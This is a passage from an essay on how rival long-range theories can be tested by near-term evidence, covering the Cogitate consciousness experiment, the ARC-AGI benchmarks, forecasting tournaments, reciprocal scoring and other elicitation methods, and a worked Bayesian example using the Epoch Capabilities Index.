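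*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a preprint defending Dehaene's theory, argues that the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions. These concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, but everyone in the experiment saw every image clearly. The objection predates the experiment. During the planning, Dehaene had preferred a second experiment, in which people play a game like Tetris and sometimes miss the images that appear behind it.

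Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary for consciousness, and that with clear images nobody can blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. This is a good answer when a prediction fails. If the workspace is supposed to broadcast everything a person is conscious of, a single clear feature that it doesn't broadcast counts against the theory. But the design is much worse at confirming a theory. A prefrontal burst after a visible image doesn't show that the burst made the image conscious, because an unseen image might have produced one too.

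Critics of integrated information theory had a similar complaint. Dehaene said that nobody had really tested its mathematical core, and the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that many other theories also place consciousness at the back of the brain. In September 2023 an open letter, which more than 100 people eventually signed, called the theory pseudoscience and described the tested predictions as idiosyncratic and not logically related to the theory's core ideas. *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* rejects the claim that the experiment tested one theory directly and the other not at all.

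That reply seems right, because the experiment was about equally far from the core of each. Ferrante and colleagues say openly that a theorist could change her view of which brain areas matter and keep the rest. We can estimate what this does to the evidence. They found the electrode data between five and nine times as probable if the prefrontal cortex had no information about a face's orientation as if it had some. Take six as the figure. Suppose also that this information should be detectable there with a probability of 60% if workspace theory is true and 20% if it's false. Then:

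likelihood ratio against the theory = (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1) = 5/3

The six-to-one result about the prefrontal cortex shrinks to 1.7 to 1 against the theory. Even perfect recordings couldn't raise this above 2 to 1 (80% against 40%), because the remaining doubt is about what the theory implies for the prefrontal cortex. A theorist would reduce that doubt by committing to a firmer implication.

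*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, also argues that the more important lesson of Cogitate is about measurements. Some other theories make the same predictions about the front or the back of the brain, so a result for or against those predictions can't single out one theory. The two theories may also not concern the same thing. The psychologist Olivia Carter told Quanta Magazine that one is about the content of experience and the other is more about working memory and attention. Mudrik (2025) describes a debate among supporters of five theories and finds that the field has not yet converged on any of them.

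Researchers are now turning to animals to test the same two theories, because they can record from single neurons more freely in animals than in patients. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory.

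### A theory of intelligence that came with a test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had more freedom than Dehaene or Tononi, because he could define what he wanted to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out some weights, the idea is:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising to the task) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

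averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 moves and the other after 50,000. They have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A company can therefore buy skill by adding training data without making its system any more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary with nearly the same title, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to this efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one manifestation of it.

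Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that being well-read gives a solver little advantage.

A puzzle score can't refute Chollet's definition of intelligence, but his argument also depends on the claim that ARC puzzles measure efficient learning in general, which could be false. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures only aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

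Developers beat the first version partly by using huge amounts of computing power, so the organisers released a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. People still found it easy, while the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. The competition strictly limited computing power, so the largest commercial models could score higher. The percentages also don't measure efficiency, which is much of what Chollet cares about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares costs and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

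### From 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games, but at launch the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

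ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and uses OpenAI's method of condensing long sessions. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

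Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter setup is arguably closer to the conditions human players had, since they could remember earlier moves and didn't have to rely on notes alone.

The number of actions bears more directly on Chollet's theory than either percentage, because it measures how much experience a player needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its baseline. In the Provider Adapter set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and they acknowledge that this didn't happen.

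### What does the fast rise show about Chollet's theory?

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet reviewed the statement before publication. The organisers said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and they add that the games are closed-ended and predictable in ways the real world isn't. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says Astra is effectively at "human parity on the benchmark".

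This caution is reasonable but has limits, because expected updates have to balance. Anyone who took the 0.5% in March as a sign that AI lacked general intelligence has to take the later scores as some evidence the other way. Suppose an observer gave a 20% chance that the best models had general intelligence, and thought a model with it would have a 90% chance of doing well on the games and a model without it a 30% chance. A high score should raise her estimate to 43%, and a low one would have lowered it to 3%.

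The low launch scores gave the theory little support, because the organisers designed each version to be easy for people and hard for existing AI, which made a gap on the first day almost guaranteed. They took a bigger risk when they predicted which gap would last, and they were wrong about action efficiency. That failure counts against their understanding of how AI systems learn, but not against the definition.

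Counting actions also leaves out part of Chollet's formula. Astra needed few moves in each game, but only after an enormous amount of training, and outsiders can't tell how much of that training resembled the games. Keeping the test games private prevents training on those games, but a developer could still train on thousands of similar ones. If OpenAI did that, Astra's score would partly reflect skill gained from experience, which Chollet was trying to exclude.

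Testing models on other unfamiliar tasks could settle some of this disagreement. If the games measure efficient learning in general, models that improved sharply on them should also need less practice at tasks such as an unfamiliar laboratory procedure or a newly invented programming language. If the games measure only an aptitude for this kind of puzzle, the improvement should be mostly limited to puzzles. Supporters of each reading could write down how much improvement they expect before anyone runs the tests.

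### Speed and closeness

| | Time until an answer | What people checked | What the theory is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch–Chalmers bet | 25 years | Whether anyone had found a clear signature | No particular theory |
| Cogitate | Five years to the first public results, seven to publication | Where and when the brain is active | Broadcasting, or integrated information |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About six months | Scores and actions in unfamiliar games | Efficiency in learning new skills |

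ARC gave the quickest answer, and its test was also the closest to the theory's core. Quick questions tend to be less relevant, but ARC's stayed close to the theory largely because Chollet chose a definition of intelligence he could measure. Dehaene and Tononi couldn't do the same for consciousness. If Dehaene defined it as prefrontal bursts, or Tononi defined it as phi, he would pass his own test without showing how his measure relates to experiences such as seeing red.

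ARC's results came quickly because AI companies released much stronger models within months, and each one gave the organisers something new to test. Human brains don't improve between experiments, so Cogitate's researchers had to learn more by recording more people in more ways, and the pandemic shut their laboratories for part of that time. But they had an advantage over ARC's organisers, because nobody had trained the 256 brains to do well on the test.

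## Can forecasters be judged before the distant outcome is known?

A reader who can't judge rival theories herself could instead check which of their proponents were right about the last three years, and trust those people about 2100. This works only if whatever made them accurate over three years also helps them forecast eighty years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave researchers a chance to check. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and argue about their forecasts. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within three years, while others asked about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned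 to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, while counting them as a single result gives only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and probably well below 65 to 1.

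The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology, though both groups were far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

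Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the third percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

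The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the participants who had been most accurate so far were about as worried about 2100 as the others.

### What can a correlation near zero show?

It doesn't show that skill over three years is useless over eighty, because a score from 38 questions is a poor measure of skill. Luck pulls the correlation towards zero:

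observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as 0.15. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces a correlation nearly that large.

Recruiting more participants wouldn't solve this, since they would all be answering the same questions about the same three years. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, everyone who doubted it would have looked more accurate at the same time. Solving the problem would take more questions, on subjects that don't all depend on one trend. The questions would also have to be relevant, and it is hard to see why someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well should be a better judge of whether AI will kill everyone.

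*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If people who disagree about 2100 make similar forecasts for 2025, their accuracy in 2025 can't show which of them to believe, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts will be near zero whoever is right.

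Karger and Rosenberg's team offers the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far enough away. Four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants held a theory like Yudkowsky's, which gives a confident prediction about the endpoint but few predictions about the years before it. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

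More of the questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99 to 91).

### Forecasts that waited 25 years

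Researchers have little direct evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy points out that the data needed to check even the precise ones may be unavailable. Tetlock's early work is one exception. He asked specialists and educated generalists, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

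The forecasters judged which of about twenty countries and groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also judged which of 40 borders or states would change through war, negotiation or secession. They spent roughly a minute on each country. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Same average rate for all | Generalists | Specialists |
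|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than the generalists at predicting which countries would go nuclear. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialists on borders had no such advantage over any time horizon.

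This is the best evidence that early results can help identify forecasters to trust, since the specialists who outperformed the generalists early still outperformed them after 25 years. But the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear among the countries on the list, and the statistical test behind the specialists' lead counts each country as a separate case at each horizon. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance. The rule that the specialists beat was weak, since it gave Sweden the same chance of going nuclear as Pakistan. The trend rule in the 2022 tournament used information about each quantity separately, which may be why it was harder to beat.

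In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Horizon | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% |

Nobody had done so by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores. But the likelihood ratio is only 89/82, or about 1.09. The two groups also give nearly the same answer for 2097, so even a reader who trusted the specialists completely would learn almost nothing about that date by choosing them over the other group. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, at 0.85 against 0.73.

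One kind of check doesn't require any waiting. A forecaster's answers for different dates should fit together, and if the risk is the same in every period they should follow the rule

P(event within T periods) = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the risk in one period. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should then give it 36% in ten and 67% in 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little by this standard, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. But the check has limits. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 should break the rule, and someone who says 0% for every date follows it perfectly.

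### A panel that keeps forecasting

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing panel of experts about AI to see whether they changed their minds as results came in. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament erred in the same direction.

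The events in the panel's long-run forecasts are still quite distant. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

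An expert whose benchmark forecasts were too low has reason to bring forward her date for AGI. To say by how much, she would have to explain how the two forecasts are connected. If she thought one underlying pace governed both, and benchmarks had moved twice as fast as she expected, she might halve the 24 years between 2026 and her original date of 2050 and say 2038. But her AGI forecast covers every occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one, and she may have had good reasons to expect some occupations to lag far behind the benchmarks.

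Agreement among the forecasters also settles the panel's question about AGI. Several researchers have similarly tried to use people's forecasts to score a prediction immediately.

### Two teams predicting each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the rules for reciprocal scoring. Suppose the question is whether a pandemic will kill a billion people by 2100. The scoring works like this:

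1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them at random into two teams that can't talk to each other.
2. Members of each team research the question and discuss it among themselves.
3. Each member submits a forecast, knowing that her prize depends on how close she comes to the other team's median.
4. The organisers calculate both medians and pay each member less the larger her squared distance from the other team's.

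If the other team's median is 4% and Anna says 6%, her penalty is (0.06 − 0.04)², or 0.0004, and she can learn it the same day.

Anna can't see the other team's work, but if she thinks its members are competent and honest and have similar evidence, her best guess at their answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an option people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking.

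Forecasters can also converge on other answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three settle on any one of these answers, none of them can gain by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too. The prize must also be large enough to justify the effort, and they must expect careful people to reach the same number. With the two-team prize, one diligent forecaster isn't enough, because one person in twelve hardly affects a median. Forecasters have to expect most of the other team to do the work.

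### When does honesty pay?

The main difficulty is shared information. Suppose a well-known report puts some risk at 2%. Anna's research points to 10%, and she weights the two equally, so she believes 6%. The other team has read the same report. Since Anna's best estimate is 6%, she expects their research to point to about 6% on average. They will then average that with the report's 2%, so she should expect their median forecast to be about 4%, even if they are honest.

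| What Anna expects from the other team | Her best report |
|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 4% |
| Forecasts already adjusted in this way once | 3% |
| Forecasts adjusted twice | 2.5% |
| Forecasts adjusted without limit | 2% |

If everyone thinks only about the prize and follows this reasoning to the end, both teams repeat the report and waste their research. John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in 1936 using a newspaper contest that readers won by picking the faces most other readers picked.

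Karger and Monrad's team give a mathematical model in which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but it assumes that forecasters have no shared starting point. Each person's only information is her own unbiased research, so her best guess at the truth is also her best guess at everyone's average. But in disputes about AI, most forecasters will have read the same few estimates.

Their model also assumes that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake, which helps when there is a shared starting point. If everyone in the example cared equally about being right and about matching the others, Anna would state about 4.7%, which is below the 6% she believes but not a copy of the report. Open discussion within large teams also helps. Suppose Anna finds an obscure but important article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too.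 The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she can safely use it unless it is in a language that none of them reads.

Two friends on different teams could also cheat by agreeing on a number and skipping the work, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous or use more than two teams.

### What happened when people tried it

Karger and Monrad's team tested the incentive in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions that would resolve on 30 June, such as that day's temperature in Sydney, the price of oil and the number of COVID cases in India. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, and another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters. In both groups the five best forecasters would win $100. A third group had a lottery that did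 not reward accuracy.

The median participant's error was below the lottery group's average error by 0.53 standard deviations in the group scored on outcomes, 0.52 in the group scored against the panel, and 0.34 in the lottery group itself. The lottery group's median can be below its own average because a few very bad forecasts raise the average. On this measure, scoring people against the panel worked about as well as scoring them on outcomes, and better than giving them no incentive. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

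The result is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. Participants could look up recent figures for every question, and they knew the expert panel could too. They were also trying to match that panel's answers, so the experiment didn't test whether two teams trying to guess each other's answers would settle on the truth.

A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020 they predicted American deaths from COVID, first under existing conditions and then under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had never communicated. In an anonymous survey, 12 of the 19 who answered said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15%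 on average.

But the teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, because most of the policies never came into force. Later research broadly supports some of the rankings, such as the low ranking for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to the teams' choice of a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, though the order they considered was stricter than most of those studied later.

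### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

Reciprocal scoring penalises anyone who disagrees with the other team, even if she is right and knows why. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that can reward a minority. In his "Bayesian truth serum", each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Her answer then earns

log(actual share giving that answer / share that people predicted)

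and she earns a second score for predicting the shares well. Suppose everyone expects 15% of respondents to say that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and 30% say it. Using logarithms to base 2, each of them earns log(30/15), or 1 point. Those who say it isn't likely earn log(70/85), or about −0.28, although they are the majority.

The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Someone who believes AI is dangerous should expect that view to be somewhat more common than a sceptic would. She should therefore expect sceptics to underestimate it, which would make it more common than the group predicted. Something like this happened in the 2022 tournament, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they start from the same background beliefs,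 and that they treat their own opinion as only one piece of evidence. Karger and Monrad's team cite a 2017 study which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

An honest answer can still be wrong. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues suggested using the same idea to find the correct answer, by choosing whichever one is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. The method works when a minority knows the answer and also knows that others are mistaken. Both sides of the AI debate claim to be in that position, but neither can yet check its predictions about 2100.

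### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen propose another approach in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before giving her own. After each turn the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, and the organisers pay earlier forecasters for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. Suppose the forecast stands at 10%, Anna moves it to 20%, and the market closes at 25%. She earns

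0.25 × log(20/10) + 0.75 × log(80/90) = 0.12

in logarithms to base 2. If later forecasters had moved it back to 10%, she would have lost 0.05.

This avoids the problem of the shared report. In reciprocal scoring, Anna has to discount what she found because the other team doesn't know it, but the last forecaster in the market has seen her forecast and can take account of what she learned. Anna can't expect better information to raise or lower her estimate on average. So if she believes 6% and expects the last forecaster to be honest and at least as well informed as she is, she should expect that person's forecast to average 6%. A proper scoring rule then gives her the same reason to report 6% as she would have if the organisers scored her against the real outcome.

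A forecaster whose payment depends on the final forecast could try to mislead the people after her and profit when it moved her way. To guard against this, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen pay the last few forecasters a flat fee, so that several people add information after anyone with that incentive. Their proof also requires forecasters to share background beliefs, but in a dispute about AI, those beliefs are a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Forecasters must also expect honesty from each other. If they expect everyone to repeat the current forecast, repeating it is the safest thing to do.

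### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Write the median of each team in reciprocal scoring as the truth plus an error that both teams share plus an error of its own:

A = truth + shared error + A's own error
B = truth + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting team B's forecast from team A's cancels both the true value and any error the teams share. A small gap between the teams therefore shows only that their separate errors are small or similar. The teams that forecast COVID deaths ranked the policies almost alike, but their combined forecast for 2021 was too low by a factor of nearly three.

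In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues accept that scoring forecasters on how well they predict opinions is less reliable than scoring them on outcomes. They call the opinion scores a "silver standard", to be used alongside the gold standard of real outcomes, and would trust them only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict results that can be checked. They suggest pairing every question that will resolve in a few years with one about the other team's forecast, so that organisers can see whether those who predict the other team well also predict outcomes accurately.

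That would be a useful check because it could expose a bad method, but it can't fully validate a good one for forecasts about 2100. Forecasters correct some of their shared errors when questions resolve, and they get no such correction on distant questions. A team that is well calibrated about next year's oil price may have a large shared error about superintelligence.

The result also depends on who is on the teams. Two teams of sceptics would probably settle on a far lower risk from AI than two teams of worried specialists. Karger, Monrad and their colleagues want to choose people by their record of accuracy instead of their opinions, which is fairer, but the records come from short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. Superforecasters were also less worried about AI than the specialists, so a panel of only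 superforecasters would penalise anyone who gave a high estimate, whether or not it was right.

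## How does one write a prediction that will count within a few years?

Two people who disagree about the distant future can write a test of their own, without a tournament or a panel of superforecasters. They should:

1. State both long-run claims so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. Ask each side what it expects to see sooner.
3. Keep the questions to which the two claims give different probabilities.
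4. Fix the source, the date and the judge.
5. Record how each answer would change each person's view.
6. Return to the question on the date.

People disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own improvement. The fast view might be that in some year before 2050, AI systems will do most AI research and make as much progress as the whole field made in the ten years to 2026. The slow view is that this won't happen. Exactly one of these views must be true, so a neutral reader can give, for example, 30% to the fast view and 70% to the slow view. If the slow view were instead that progress would stop, both views could be false, and the reader would need a third probability for the outcomes in between.

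Supporters of the fast view might expect AI to be improving noticeably faster by the end of 2027, because AI systems already do part of the research. Their opponents might expect AI to keep improving at roughly its recent pace. To test these expectations, both sides need a measure of how good AI is. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

### What the index measures

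A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. In a simple version:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

If the slope is 0.2, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 88% on one ten points easier, and 12% on one ten points harder. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

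Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The *FAQ* also says that when the index was launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, a rise of 14 points would multiply the horizon by seven, and a rise of 25 points would multiply it by 32.

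### How fast has it been rising?

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models since then. With data up to 1 September 2026, the line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the rate rose in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

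Progress in 2026 has been faster than either line. The best score at the start of the year was 155, for GPT-5.2 Pro. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Changes in how Epoch AI calculates the index may account for some of this rise of about 19 points in under eleven months. The fitted line gave 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

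Suppose the two sides choose the question "Will the index rise by at least 25 points during 2027?" A high score at the end of 2026 makes a yes harder. If the record is still 174 on 31 December 2026, the index must reach 199 for a yes, but the fitted line reaches only about 184 by the end of 2027. This matters to the slow side, which might worry that 25 points isn't far enough above the pace of 2026.

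### Recording the answers in advance

Let the probability of a yes be 60% if the fast view is true and 10% if the slow view is true. (Both figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio of a yes is then 6, and the neutral reader moves from 30% to 72% if the answer is yes and to 16% if it is no. Two committed people who accept the same figures would move as well:

| | Confidence in the fast view now | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
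|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 80% | 50% | 96% | 64% |
| Neutral reader | 30% | 25% | 72% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 12.5% | 24% | 2.3% |

The supporter gives a yes only a 50% chance because she allows for a 20% chance that she is wrong about the fast view. The sceptic's figure is 12.5% rather than 10% for the same reason. An interviewer who asked them only how likely a yes was would get a ratio of 4 instead of 6. He should instead ask each person how likely a yes is if they are right, and how likely it is if their opponent is right.

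Real opponents will often disagree about those figures too, so each should write down a full row of the table. If the sceptic writes 5% for both answers, the question doesn't test her view, and it's better to learn this before waiting a year for the result. A written row also makes it harder for her to decide afterwards that she had expected a yes all along.

When the date comes, each person should give a new estimate just before the result and another just after it. Suppose other news has already raised the sceptic's estimate from 5% to 12%, and a yes then raises it to 15%. Someone who compared only her first and last figures might attribute the whole ten-point rise to the index. By her own likelihood ratio, the yes should have raised her estimate from 12% to 45%. She should have to explain why she moved less, though she may have a good reason.

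### Three ways the example could go wrong

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, so old scores change. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, but Epoch AI's September table gives the same model 162.5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a larger change, to the statistical method itself. Epoch AI also says in its FAQ that it may revisit the two scores that fix the scale. If it stretched the scale, a rise of 25 points would require less progress in AI.

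The two sides can deal with most of this by taking both scores from the same edition of the index. They can also express the threshold as a multiple of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That gap is now 20 points, so a 25-point threshold would be written as 1.25 times the gap, which would represent the same improvement even if Epoch AI doubled every distance on the scale.

Measurement error would remain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a typical error of about two points. If the errors in the starting and final scores are about that size and independent, a true rise of 22 points would be measured as 25 or more about 14% of the time. *General capability*, a forum post, raises a deeper objection that the size of a step on the scale depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 174 to 199 may not be the same amount of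 improvement as a rise from 149 to 174.

A genuine rise in the index could also have a cause other than AI doing research. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with research, but the post suggests that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. More computing power could also raise the index, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Progress in a single field might be enough too, since a model's scores can differ by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives that model 170 for mathematics and 164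 for software.

The 10% chance of a yes under the slow view has to cover all of these possibilities. If the view's supporters decide that the chance should be 25%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2.4, and the neutral reader moves to 51% instead of 72%.

Finally, companies might stop training their best models for part of 2027. Several are already discussing a slower pace. Zvi, in *AI #197*, describes a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need to "pace the frontier". A pause would probably produce a no, even if AI had been speeding up its own development until then. Cancelling the question isn't a good solution, because fast progress is one of the things most likely to alarm people into a pause. It's better to treat a pause as a separate result:

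| Result | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Neutral reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| No, without a pause | 15% | 80% | 7% |
| No, after a pause | 25% | 10% | 52% |

On these invented figures, a "no" after a pause should make the neutral reader more confident in the fast view. If someone had recorded only "yes" and "no", she would have moved to 16%.

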